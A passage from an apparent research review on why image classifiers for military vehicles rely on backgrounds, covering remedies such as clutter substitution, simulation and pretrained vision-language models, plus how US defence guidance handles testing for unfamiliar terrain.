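| DenseNet | 66.6% | 85.4% | 66.4% | 85.3% |

The gains are large, but they depend on which layer the networks match. Matching an earlier layer raised MobileNet's score on the held-out images to 93.2% and lowered VGG11's to 83.5%. Choosing the layer well requires validation images with new backgrounds, which a team with images from only one site does not have.

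The solid-colour test is also easier than a real change of scene. Arif and colleagues compared split training with a simpler method, training a network first on cut-out vehicles and then on whole images. With the simple network, the simpler method scored 83.9% on solid backgrounds but only 69.2% on the ordinary held-out images, less than standard training scored. A plain background resembles the cut-outs, so a high score on it doesn't show that a network can handle unfamiliar terrain. The held-out images are better evidence, although their heat patterns changed along with their backgrounds.

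Another difficulty is that Arif and colleagues subtracted the vehicle's average brightness from every pixel before the images reached the network. They describe doing this for the whole dataset, and calculating the average requires the vehicle's outline. A system in use would have to estimate that average before it knew exactly where the vehicle was.

The experiment did not test learning from little data, since its dataset had 116,640 images, and it included no real infrared images. The closest it came to testing real images was with colour photographs of ten everyday classes, using 2,000 training images per class. In that test, split training raised accuracy from 58.0% to 65.6%, compared with 73.1% for a network that used cut-out objects throughout.

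### New clutter for radar chips

Clutter substitution keeps the vehicle and its radar shadow and replaces everything else in the training chips. Peng and colleagues used either blank pixels or random noise with roughly the statistics of radar clutter, so they did not have to record new backgrounds. They trained on both the original and altered chips of the ten MSTAR vehicle types. Each altered chip works as an artificial counterexample because its clutter no longer helps identify the vehicle.

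Contrastive feature alignment adds a second requirement. The network must name the vehicle in both versions of a chip and also produce similar features for both. Peng and colleagues minimise

½ · (error on original + error on altered chip) + λ · (difference between their features)

where λ sets the importance of the last term. They start from a network that already performs well on ordinary chips, and give extra weight to the features that change most when the clutter changes. This weighting improved accuracy by only about a quarter of a point compared with treating all features equally.

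They then repeated the clutter tests they had used on ordinary networks, with real clutter that had not appeared in training and with clutter about 40% brighter. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost.

| Network | Real clutter, standard | Real clutter, aligned | Brighter clutter, standard | Brighter clutter, aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-ConvNet | 47.6 | 0.9 | 50.8 | 4.8 |
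| AM-CNN | 48.9 | 0.5 | 34.6 | 3.4 |
| MVGGNet | 69.7 | −0.1 | 72.7 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 56.7 | 1.1 | 51.0 | 17.5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 72.7 | 4.8 | 68.4 | 19.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 64.8 | 3.7 | 54.4 | 21.5 |

This is the strongest result for any remedy on military vehicles. Clutter's share of the credit also fell below 10% in every network. Most of the improvement seems to come from substitution. In a test with ResNet-18, adding alignment to substitution raised accuracy on real clutter by more than 4 points, a small part of the 56 points that the full method recovered. Using only blank or only noisy chips was worse than mixing them, in one case by more than 37 points.

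The three general-purpose networks still lost 18 to 22 points of accuracy when the clutter became brighter (last column), while the three designed for radar kept nearly all of theirs. Training with a wider range of noise brightness might help, but Peng and colleagues do not report testing this.

Because the new clutter was pasted in, the test shows that the networks stopped relying on the old clutter, but not that they would recognise a vehicle recorded in a city or beside trees. Shaya's scene-change results suggest that this is much harder.

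Outlining the vehicle and discarding the clutter requires good outlines for the test chips as well as the training chips. When Peng and colleagues used the existing MSTAR outlines for both, ResNet-18 scored 97.3% whatever the clutter. But those outlines come from 3D models of vehicles whose type is already known. When a program found the outlines in the images instead, accuracy fell 40.9 points from 95.2% on new clutter. Contrastive alignment needs good outlines only for the training chips, whose vehicle types are known.

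Causal regularisation does not use outlines. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) add a second network that takes the same chip as input and outputs a weight for each of the first network's features. Training minimises the ordinary error plus a fraction of the error after reweighting, with the aim of strengthening vehicle features and weakening background features. On MSTAR's standard test, this raised accuracy from 92.8% to 98.6% for VGG16, from 95.7% to 98.2% for ResNet-18 and from 98.4% to 99.2% for A-ConvNet.

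Dong and colleagues also held out a steeper radar angle and other variants of the T-72 tank. VGG16's accuracy improved from 96.4% to 98.4% on the steeper angle and from 90.9% to 94.0% on the variants, but they did not test new backgrounds. Higher accuracy on the standard test is weak evidence of less background reliance, because the clutter there helps to identify the vehicles. The method also has no information about which features belong to the background. It learns its weights from the labels, so it could strengthen the clutter's features if clutter predicts the labels. The second network also adds many adjustable settings, which may account for some of the gain.

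Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Causal Inference Framework for SAR Target Recognition*, ran a more relevant test by using unfamiliar backgrounds. Their method estimates the background's contribution to a prediction and removes it, without adding settings to the network. They report that it improved several networks in this test, which used MSTAR and SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs measured radar chips with simulated ones. Calling a method causal does not guarantee that it separates vehicle from ground, so the claim needs at least a test with changed clutter.

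### Simulated and generated vehicles

A 3D model makes it possible to show the same vehicle in many places, even when all real recordings come from a single site. The Dutch research institute TNO has studied this for visible-light images. In *The effect of simulation variety*, Eker, Heslinga and colleagues (2023) used 3D models of military vehicles to create images with varied backgrounds, textures, distances and rotations. They trained a detector on these images and tested it on real photographs.

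These programs are detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle in a picture and name it. They are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects correct names, missed vehicles, false alarms and how well the boxes fit. A more lenient version, mAP50, accepts looser boxes and so depends more on correct names. Trained on simulated images alone, the 2023 detector reached an mAP of 76 and an mAP50 of 95 for four fairly distinct vehicle types.

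Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024), in *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, made the task harder with 15 types, including several similar tanks and howitzers. They simulated 800 images per type and added 2, 8 or 24 real ones from the internet. They also compared a varied set of simulated images with a plain one. The varied set used 100 background scenes, several paint textures, all headings and a continuous range of distances. The plain set used 4 scenes, one texture, four headings and three distances. The table gives the mAP of Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, on 449 real test images.

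| Real images per type | No simulated images | Plain simulation | Varied simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Not applicable | 19.2 | 33.8 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 40.6 | 55.9 |
| 8 | 55.4 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| 24 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 76.2 |

Adding two real images per type to the varied simulation raised its score by 22 points, but those images were far from enough by themselves. With 24 real images, the plain simulation no longer helped, but the varied one still added 4 points.

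Variety clearly mattered, but Heslinga and colleagues changed the scenes, distances, headings and textures together, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the backgrounds. They also measured detection accuracy, not background reliance. The real images came from the internet, where pictures of one vehicle type probably show several places. Two images from a single test range might be less useful, or might even teach the model to associate the vehicle with that range.

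TNO's later work replaces 3D models with an image generator. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, started with FLUX, a model that generates pictures from text. Such models can draw a generic armoured vehicle but know little about particular types. Fokkinga and colleagues therefore adapted a separate copy to each of the same 15 types, using only 8 or 24 real images:

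1. A program that describes images wrote a caption for each real picture, covering the vehicle, terrain, light and weather.
2. FLUX learned from these pictures and captions through a small set of added parameters, with its original ones frozen.
3. A language model wrote new captions with other surroundings, and FLUX generated 150 pictures per type from them.
4. Another program drew a box around each vehicle, and the detector trained on the result.

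The generator often produced front views of the vehicle even when instructed to use another angle. In a second version, Fokkinga and colleagues guided the generator with outlines and edges taken from 3D models. The table shows mAP50 on the same real test images. These scores can't be compared with those in the previous table because the detector is different.

| Training images | 8 real per type | 24 real per type |
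| --- | --- | --- |
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and edge-guided generated | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and 3D simulation | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, edge-guided generated and 3D simulation | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The generated images helped most when real ones were scarce, and making them required no additional photographs. The same number of conventionally simulated images helped more, but conventional simulation requires a 3D model of every vehicle. As in the 2024 study, the scores measure only detection accuracy. Fokkinga and colleagues did not swap backgrounds or remove the vehicles, so a detector could have improved while still relying just as much on the surroundings.

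The new captions may weaken the link between vehicle and background because they place the vehicle in other surroundings. But if all eight pictures of a tank show the same gravel, that tank's copy of the generator may learn gravel as part of the tank and keep drawing it. A background-only test on the generated images would reveal this before anyone trained a detector on them.

### Side effects

Most of these remedies deliberately discard context, which can hurt performance. On ordinary MSTAR chips, where the background is an accidental clue, Peng and colleagues' method changed accuracy by only +0.1 to −1.3 points. The loss could be greater in visible-light images, where roads and tracks may help a system find a distant vehicle even if they do little to identify its type.

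Pasting and simulation can also introduce new shortcuts. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) note that the quality of 3D models varies considerably between vehicle types, often because the models come from different sources. If the howitzer model is cruder than the others, a detector could learn to identify howitzers by that crudeness. Edge-guided generation has a similar weakness, because the edges cover only the vehicle. Fokkinga and colleagues found that the vehicle and background could differ in sharpness and blend imperfectly. They saw no harm in their tests, where most vehicles were large and close, but warn that the mismatch may matter for small or distant ones.

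A few real images may correct such faults. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the large gains from adding real images to simulated ones, though they consider the cause an open question. They cite evidence that detectors trained on real and simulated images differ mainly in their later layers. If so, a little real data could change how the network combines details without reteaching the details themselves. They also report several studies in which making the simulation more varied helped more than making it more realistic, which is encouraging for teams that can't produce photorealistic images of a rare vehicle.

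Methods designed for classifiers often fit detectors poorly. A classifier works on a radar chip with one vehicle near the centre, but a detector searches a whole scene in which the vehicle may fill a tiny area. One common remedy trains a network to produce features that do not reveal where an image came from. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe work in which this brought detectors only limited gains, probably because the background dominates features taken from the whole image. Later methods also apply the idea to the area around each object.

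Replacing the whole background, as Peng and colleagues do, could harm a detector, because a detector has to learn that rocks, sheds and civilian cars are not tanks, and it can't learn that from blank pixels or noise. Mosaic augmentation, which joins parts of several training images into one picture, is less drastic because it keeps real surroundings. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that it weakens links between object and background, but if each vehicle was photographed at only one site, each piece would still show the vehicle against its usual background.

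The same limit affects methods that mix the visual style of different training images inside the network. According to a study that Hofmeijer and colleagues review, these methods add little variety when all the images come from one source. In that study, detectors did significantly better on unfamiliar images when the average and spread of each feature were instead multiplied by random factors. With images from a single site, this could imitate changes in light or sensor settings, but it would not supply the shapes of trees, walls or wreckage that the site lacks, so a team would still need images or models of other places.

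## Do large pretrained models remove the problem?

A team with images from only one site can start from a model that has already learned from millions of pictures of other places. This earlier training on a large, general collection is called pretraining. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, describe three ways to use the resulting model:

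- Full fine-tuning continues training the whole network on the team's own labelled images.
- Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new last layer.
- Zero-shot use needs no further training. The team describes each class in words, and the model picks the description that fits the picture best.

Zero-shot use requires a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text together. CLIP and its relatives have one encoder that turns a picture x into a list of numbers, I(x), and another that turns a description of class c into a list of the same length, T(c). Then

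predicted class = the c with the highest similarity between I(x) and T(c)

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors.

Large pretrained models are attractive when labelled images are scarce. Patel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, gives unknown terrain and new kinds of vehicle as reasons to try them. Early scores are encouraging. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 military vehicle classes. Zero-shot accuracy ranged from 31.0% for one of the original CLIP models to 88.5% for a much larger, newer one. Fine-tuning a third model on 16 images per class raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 93.3%.

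Most of these photographs were sharp and centered on the vehicle, and some of them may have been in the models' pretraining data. The scores also don't measure how much the models relied on the background.

### Larger models and better data

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public vision-language models, all zero-shot, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable settings). The tests used ImageNet; CelebA, the celebrity-face task in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour; and UrbanCars, in which both the background and a second object can be misleading. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

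| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | Not applicable | 0.68 | 0.27 |

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to performance on UrbanCars. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% scored 86.4% and 31.2%, respectively, on UrbanCars' worst group.

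Larger models often have better training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars' worst group. Size had no reliable effect on the worst-group score, though, so the lower average is not good evidence that size does harm. The larger model scored higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13, and in one model family the score rose from 52.8% to 79.2% and then fell to 58.4% as the models grew.

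The results for separate groups suggest that backgrounds are not the main reason. Larger models still tended to be more accurate when only the background was misleading. The correlation between model size and accuracy was then 0.49, almost the same as when nothing was misleading (0.52). It fell to 0.25 when only the second object was misleading, and to 0.16 when both were.

Training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection of about two billion captioned pictures, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars' worst group, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap of almost 25 points to curation alone, but their other results make that doubtful. Models trained on DataComp-1B, which is filtered, and CommonPool-1B, which is not, both averaged 62.0%, and those trained on the curated MetaCLIP-400M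 averaged only 47.5%. The models trained on each collection also differed in design. Curation may help a great deal when done well, but it doesn't guarantee good results.

Zero-shot scores also depend on how the classes are described. If "a photo of a sedan car" fits its class less well than "a photo of a truck car" fits the other class, worst-group accuracy can fall even without a shortcut. With a different set of 80 sentence templates, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.19 instead of 0.05, though the overall pattern was the same.

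### Waterbirds and dogs

Roder and Schweighofer tested three pretrained models on the benchmarks they had used for background swapping. CLIP compared each picture with the class names. They told Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, to ignore the background. SAM 3 outlines whatever a text prompt names, and they took the class with the largest outlined area as its answer. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the range over three difficulty levels for each Spawrious design.

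| Benchmark | CLIP | Qwen3-VL | SAM 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 31.5% | 70.6% | 38.0% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 79.6–90.3% | 72.8–85.7% | 51.4–59.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 79.9–92.4% | 73.8–85.7% | 51.2–64.0% |

On Waterbirds, all three models did worse than a ResNet-50 with standard training on the full training set (74.9%). Qwen3-VL did far better than a ResNet-50 trained without counterexamples (33.4%), but its score dropped significantly without the instruction. Such an instruction helps only if someone already suspects that the background is a problem, and it would not specify which part of a radar image is background.

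Roder and Schweighofer suggest two reasons why CLIP did so much better on dogs. Dogs are very common in pretraining pictures, and they have no strong link with any one background in Spawrious, whereas waterbirds are usually near water. If this is right, military vehicles may be more like waterbirds, since they are rarer in public pictures and tend to appear in a few typical settings. But the experiment did not separate this explanation from the effect of the class names. "Labrador" is a common word in captions, while "waterbird" is rare and contains the word "water".

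Results also vary widely between versions of CLIP. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports a zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 51.3% for a smaller CLIP model and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, a newer relative. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports better results for the original CLIP, but its accuracy still fell 18 points, from 88.3% for waterbirds on water to 70.1% for waterbirds on land.

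A good result on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on another either. The version of CLIP that scored 31.5% on Waterbirds scored 78.4% on UrbanCars in the 194-model study. It was one of only six models in that study to rank in the top 20 on both UrbanCars and CelebA.

Zaazou and Thomas looked for the cause in the image encoder. They pasted objects onto random backgrounds to make 300,000 scenes, and compared the encoder's list of numbers for each scene with the sum of its lists for the object and the background alone. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 for SigLIP 2 and 0.8 for CLIP, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for networks trained on ImageNet labels. To a fair approximation, then,

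numbers for the scene ≈ numbers for the object + numbers for the background

so the background can still influence the match with a class description. But the same structure suggests a remedy. Zaazou and Thomas paste one object onto many backgrounds and average the results, which leaves much the same background contribution for every object. They then train the encoder to produce that average wherever the object appears. With no counterexamples in the later training set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90%. The training pictures used the same bird and scene collections as Waterbirds, so this was a favourable test, but the method needed only about 50 outlined objects to come close to its best results.

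### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning raises two separate concerns. The model may keep a shortcut from pretraining, and it may learn a new one from the team's own images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a result for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of classifier, that helps with both:

final settings = w* + P(w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the pretrained settings, w* depends only on the new images, and P keeps the part of w₀ that concerns features missing from those images. Fine-tuning therefore replaces what the model had learned about anything that varies in the new images and leaves the rest unchanged.

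Suppose again that every tank in the new images is on gravel and every truck is on grass. The background varies between gravel and grass, so the new data determine how the classifier uses them, and pretraining cannot prevent it from telling the vehicles apart by background. Snow never appears in the new images, so the classifier's response to snow comes from pretraining, whether or not that response is useful.

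Deep networks don't follow the formula exactly, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with tinted ImageNet pictures. In one test, the tint predicted the class in the fine-tuning images but not in the test images, and pretrained models did hardly any better than models trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy. In another, the tint appeared only in the test images, and pretraining helped substantially. Pretraining therefore helped with unfamiliar conditions but did little about a misleading link in the fine-tuning data.

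In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested whether shortcuts learned in pretraining survive fine-tuning. They pretrained a network on a version of ImageNet with a yellow square added to some of the dog pictures, then fine-tuned it on other tasks whose images had no squares. Adding the square to test images still caused errors, though fewer after full fine-tuning than after training only the last layer. When they also added squares to the fine-tuning images, spread evenly across classes, full fine-tuning removed the shortcut, but training only the last layer did not remove it completely.

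A network can learn to rely on ordinary picture content during pretraining and still rely on it after fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to separate dogs from cats using pictures in which people appeared only with dogs, then fine-tuned it on pictures without people. The presence of a person still strongly affected the network's answers, even when fine-tuning updated all of its weights.

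The remedy is better fine-tuning data. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning set could correct an inherited bias, often with little loss of performance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got a more robust hair-colour classifier from 64 carefully balanced pictures than from all of CelebA. For a military team, a few images of each vehicle on several kinds of ground might therefore be more useful than many from one site. But those images have to include counterexamples, which the team may not have.

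Fine-tuning a pretrained model can leave a shortcut in place. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a component of a chest X-ray model that responded to text printed in the corner of the scan. Of the 123 images where it did this before full fine-tuning, it still did so in 121 afterwards. The text was also linked to disease rates in the fine-tuning images, so training did not penalise the shortcut.

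Fine-tuning can strengthen a shortcut. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), fine-tuning on a small collection of eye images more than doubled a measure of reliance on the patient's age without improving the model's overall score. This did not happen with a larger collection, but age was also less closely tied to disease in that collection, so the difference may not be due to size.

### Tests on military vehicles

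The closest 2026 test on military vehicles is *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), from TNO, the institute that produced the simulated vehicle images. It used a recent CLIP-type model to sort 289 vehicles cut out of three public videos from Ukraine into broad classes, such as truck or armoured personnel carrier. Zero-shot accuracy was 81% and 88% on two videos but only 45% on the third. The same model had scored 81.0% on the 18 classes of public photographs.

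The third video was of low quality, which may explain its poor result. Alblas and colleagues also suspect that the model's numbers for a military vehicle partly reflect its surroundings. The numbers for dog pictures formed clear groups by breed, but those for the Ukraine pictures differed between videos and did not group consistently by vehicle class. Alblas and colleagues suggest that the model had seen dogs in many places but military vehicles in fewer. The evidence is weak because the videos also differ in sharpness, angle and the vehicles they show, and nobody swapped the backgrounds.

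Van Woerden and colleagues found another way fine-tuning can harm a model. They covered part of each photograph with small grey dots to imitate snow. With 30% of the picture covered, a model with a newly trained last layer scored 43.1%, while the same model used zero-shot scored 49.1%. On clear pictures, the model with the new layer was far more accurate. A fully fine-tuned model did about as well as the zero-shot model, or better, at every level of snow. Heat maps for another model showed its attention spreading to the background when grey streaks imitating rain covered 20% of the picture. This could mean that a model relies more on context when the vehicle is harder to see, but heat maps alone cannot establish that.

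Models that answer questions about pictures can also report objects that aren't there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests for this directly by removing an object from a photograph and then asking the model whether the object is present. It treats wrong "yes" answers as a sign that the model is inferring the object from its usual setting. Extra training on such cases reduced these errors in models including Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5.

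*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example in which Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered that an object suggested by the scene was absent, but one chosen example doesn't show how often the model does this. No one appears to have published a background-swap test of the latest general-purpose models on military vehicles. These models may do much better than the mostly smaller and older ones described here.

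### Pretraining on radar images

Models pretrained on colour photographs may not suit other sensors. Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that the way these models learned to match pictures with text may fit thermal images poorly. In early tests on MSTAR, Shaya found that classifiers built on frozen features from CLIP, or from a radar version called SARCLIP, did much worse than fine-tuned networks. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) trained a model to caption MSTAR chips but left zero-shot use for future work.

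SARATR-X was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. Shaya fine-tuned it on the same inputs as ConvNeXt, which was pretrained on photographs.

| Test | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR, full chip | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, vehicle removed | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, full chip | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, vehicle removed | 67.5% | 63.3% |
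| New scenes, full chip | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| New scenes, background removed | 26.1% | 30.8% |

SARATR-X and ConvNeXt were almost equally accurate on full chips from familiar scenes, but SARATR-X was 4 to 6 points more accurate when the vehicle was removed. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. Because each network was retrained on chips without vehicles, the test supports only the narrower claim that SARATR-X can get more information from clutter. In the new scenes, removing the background raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, so the background had reduced their accuracy by similar amounts.

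Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a model to represent the texture of terrain, but did not test this. The comparison also covers only one radar model and one fine-tuning recipe. SARATR-X ran on chips enlarged from 128 to 224 pixels, and Shaya did not search for the best training settings for either model.

The ranking on new scenes is particularly uncertain because the official ATRNet-STAR benchmark gives the opposite order, with SARATR-X at 19.5% and ConvNeXt at 16.5%. In both sets of results, pretraining on radar images left most of the scene-change problem unsolved.

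### Why better models can rely on the background less or more

The ImageNet results showed that a stronger network can get more information from backgrounds alone and still depend on them less when the object is visible. SARATR-X probably did better on clutter alone because it is also better at extracting information.

How much weight a model gives the background depends largely on its training images. ImageNet shows most kinds of object in many places, so a network makes fewer training errors as it gets better at recognising objects. In MSTAR, the clutter predicts the vehicle type in both the training and the test chips, so a network can improve its score by getting better at recognising either the vehicle or the clutter. This may be why the most accurate of the eight networks that Li and colleagues examined also gave clutter more weight than any of the others did.

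"Better" also means different things in these studies. The ImageNet comparisons ranked networks by accuracy, while the 194-model study looked at size, data and accuracy separately. The hardest test in the 194-model study also included a second misleading object.

A team whose images show each vehicle at only one site therefore faces a risk whether or not it fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning can greatly improve recognition of the vehicles, but it can also teach the model to associate each vehicle with its site. Zero-shot use avoids that, but keeps any links between vehicles and places that the model learned from public pictures.

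## What do these findings imply for testing a system before it is used in combat?

A photograph benchmark tests every model on the same fixed images, and a wrong answer harms nobody. In combat, a target-recognition system has to work on terrain its developers may never have recorded, while an enemy tries to make it fail.

The enemy also decides where to put its vehicles. In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied attempts to hide objects from military AI with specially calculated patterns. They concluded that such attacks are hard to design and deploy, and that cheaper and more practical methods often work better. Parking a vehicle somewhere unusual could be one of those methods if the classifier relies on the background. Photograph classifiers made more errors when backgrounds were chosen to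 mislead them than when backgrounds were random. An enemy can also put decoys where analysts expect real vehicles.

Mistakes are harder to notice in use than in a benchmark, because people may learn the correct label late or never. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and installing a software update takes hours. But the time needed to notice the fault varies greatly and can depend on luck and how often people make spot checks.

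Average accuracy is also a poor measure of the danger to civilians and friendly troops. Precision, the share of vehicles labelled as tanks that really are tanks, is more relevant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier recognises 90% of tanks and wrongly labels 2% of other vehicles as tanks. Its precision is 98% if half the vehicles in the test are tanks, but 31% on a road where one vehicle in 100 is a tank. If civilian trucks parked in typical tank surroundings raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%, precision on that road falls to 8%. A test therefore needs realistic numbers of civilian vehicles in the places where tanks usually appear.

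### How familiar scenes can hide a failure

If a share p of the test images comes from new scenes, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) · accuracy in familiar scenes + p · accuracy in new scenes

Shaya's radar network scored 96.8% in its training scenes and 22.8% in new ones. A test set with 90% familiar and 10% new scenes would therefore give

0.9 × 96.8 + 0.1 × 22.8 = 89.4%

A buyer might find 89.4% acceptable, but a unit that used the network only in new scenes would get 22.8%. This example uses civilian vehicles and is not an estimate for any military system.

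The mix can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong network. Shaya's target-only network did slightly worse in familiar scenes but better in new ones.

| Share of new scenes in the test | Network using the full chip | Network using the target area only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 96.8% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| 20% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| 50% | 59.8% | 62.8% |
| 100% | 22.8% | 30.8% |

The network that does worse in new scenes scores higher overall unless new scenes make up more than about 21% of the test. Reporting results for familiar and new scenes separately avoids this problem and lets a commander use the figure that fits the mission.

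### Failures in the field

The two best-known accounts of military failures involve changes of this kind, but neither shows that background reliance was the cause. In one, the Air Force missile program had about 25% accuracy but 90% confidence. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

The other account concerns Project Maven, whose accuracy was below 30% in poor conditions, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the project, told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, she said, they failed to recognise tanks, as well as objects in snow.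 They also could not tell when a tank had lost its turret, so they were no help in assessing whether a strike had worked.

Of these cases, the Philippine one is the closest to a background failure because of its green background, but the change of objects could also explain it. Snow can cover a vehicle as well as the ground, so a failure in snow could come from a change in either. Swapping the backgrounds or showing the system only the target might have separated these causes, but no such test appears to be public.

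The Maven team responded to the failures in Ukraine by collecting new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10% and 30%, began to recover after retraining. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes the team asking companies to retrain algorithms overnight. The recovery doesn't show what caused the failures, because the new images included both unfamiliar vehicles and unfamiliar ground. Training on a column of tanks on one road could also create a new shortcut, although nobody has reported that it did.

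More recent evidence is mixed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the system as telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", which is easier than naming a vehicle type. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but accuracy on ships remains disappointing despite an enormous amount of data. On a boat with only one camera, even a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking.

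### What US guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, which checks whether a system works in the conditions of its intended use. It requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The set must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data. Test plans must describe how well the data cover the conditions expected in use, and testers must gather evidence of performance across the full range of those conditions.

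These rules are demanding, but they don't explicitly require testers to hold out whole sites. A test set of near-duplicate radar chips could therefore satisfy the rule against shared examples and still give a network a high score for recognising the ground. The requirement for unfamiliar examples helps, but the manual sets no minimum share, and the calculation above shows that a 10% share can reveal little.

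| Precaution | What the manual requires | What it leaves to the test team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate test data | No shared examples, and no access for developers | Keeping each parking place or site out of either the training or the test data |
| New conditions | Some examples unlike the training data | How many new sites to use, and which vehicles to record there |
| Reporting | Evidence across the full range of conditions | Whether to give accuracy for each combination of vehicle and terrain |
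| Reasons for an answer | An evaluation of how well people can interpret the model's decisions | Whether to run background-only, target-only and background-swap tests |

The manual suggests checking whether combinations of features found in the operating environment also appear in the data, which is close to the missing group test. For vehicles, this could mean listing every combination of type, terrain and season and marking those with no images. If a dataset showed tanks only on gravel and trucks only on grass, the list would reveal that it had no images of tanks on grass or trucks on gravel.

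The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice for earlier stages of development. It recommends data cards, short documents that record where, when and why a team collected its data. It also warns that tests cover too few situations for good results to be enough, and that testers need to establish whether a system reached its decisions for valid reasons. This last point is the strongest official support for the background tests that researchers recommend, because a classifier that identifies a tank by the gravel around it can pass a test for an invalid reason.

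Other US guidance supports testing against an active opponent. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), defines operational testing as representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries. A 2025 Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems also includes adversarial testing. For vehicle recognition, testers could let an opposing team choose where to park the vehicles, without telling the developers. Even if the system had no failures at ten new sites, that would be weak evidence of its reliability, since a system that fails at a quarter of all sites would pass such a test about 6% of the time.

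Testing also has to continue after the system enters service. The manual requires plans to identify the tests needed when a model is retrained, and testers must make it possible to detect changes in the incoming data promptly. Software can start checking for such changes before true labels arrive by comparing new images with the training images and flagging unfamiliar terrain. However, retraining overnight, as in Ukraine, leaves little time to check the new version at sites it has not seen. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a paper by a former NGA director for analysis, describes the opposite problem, in which approval processes prevent rapid updates to a model. Maintaining a set of test sites withheld from training would help with both problems, because testers could quickly run each new version on it.

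### Letting the system abstain

A system can pass an image to a person instead of naming the vehicle when its confidence is low. This works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and the Air Force program wasn't. If its confidence stayed near 90% on most images, a rule that sent every image below 80% to a person would have missed most of its errors.

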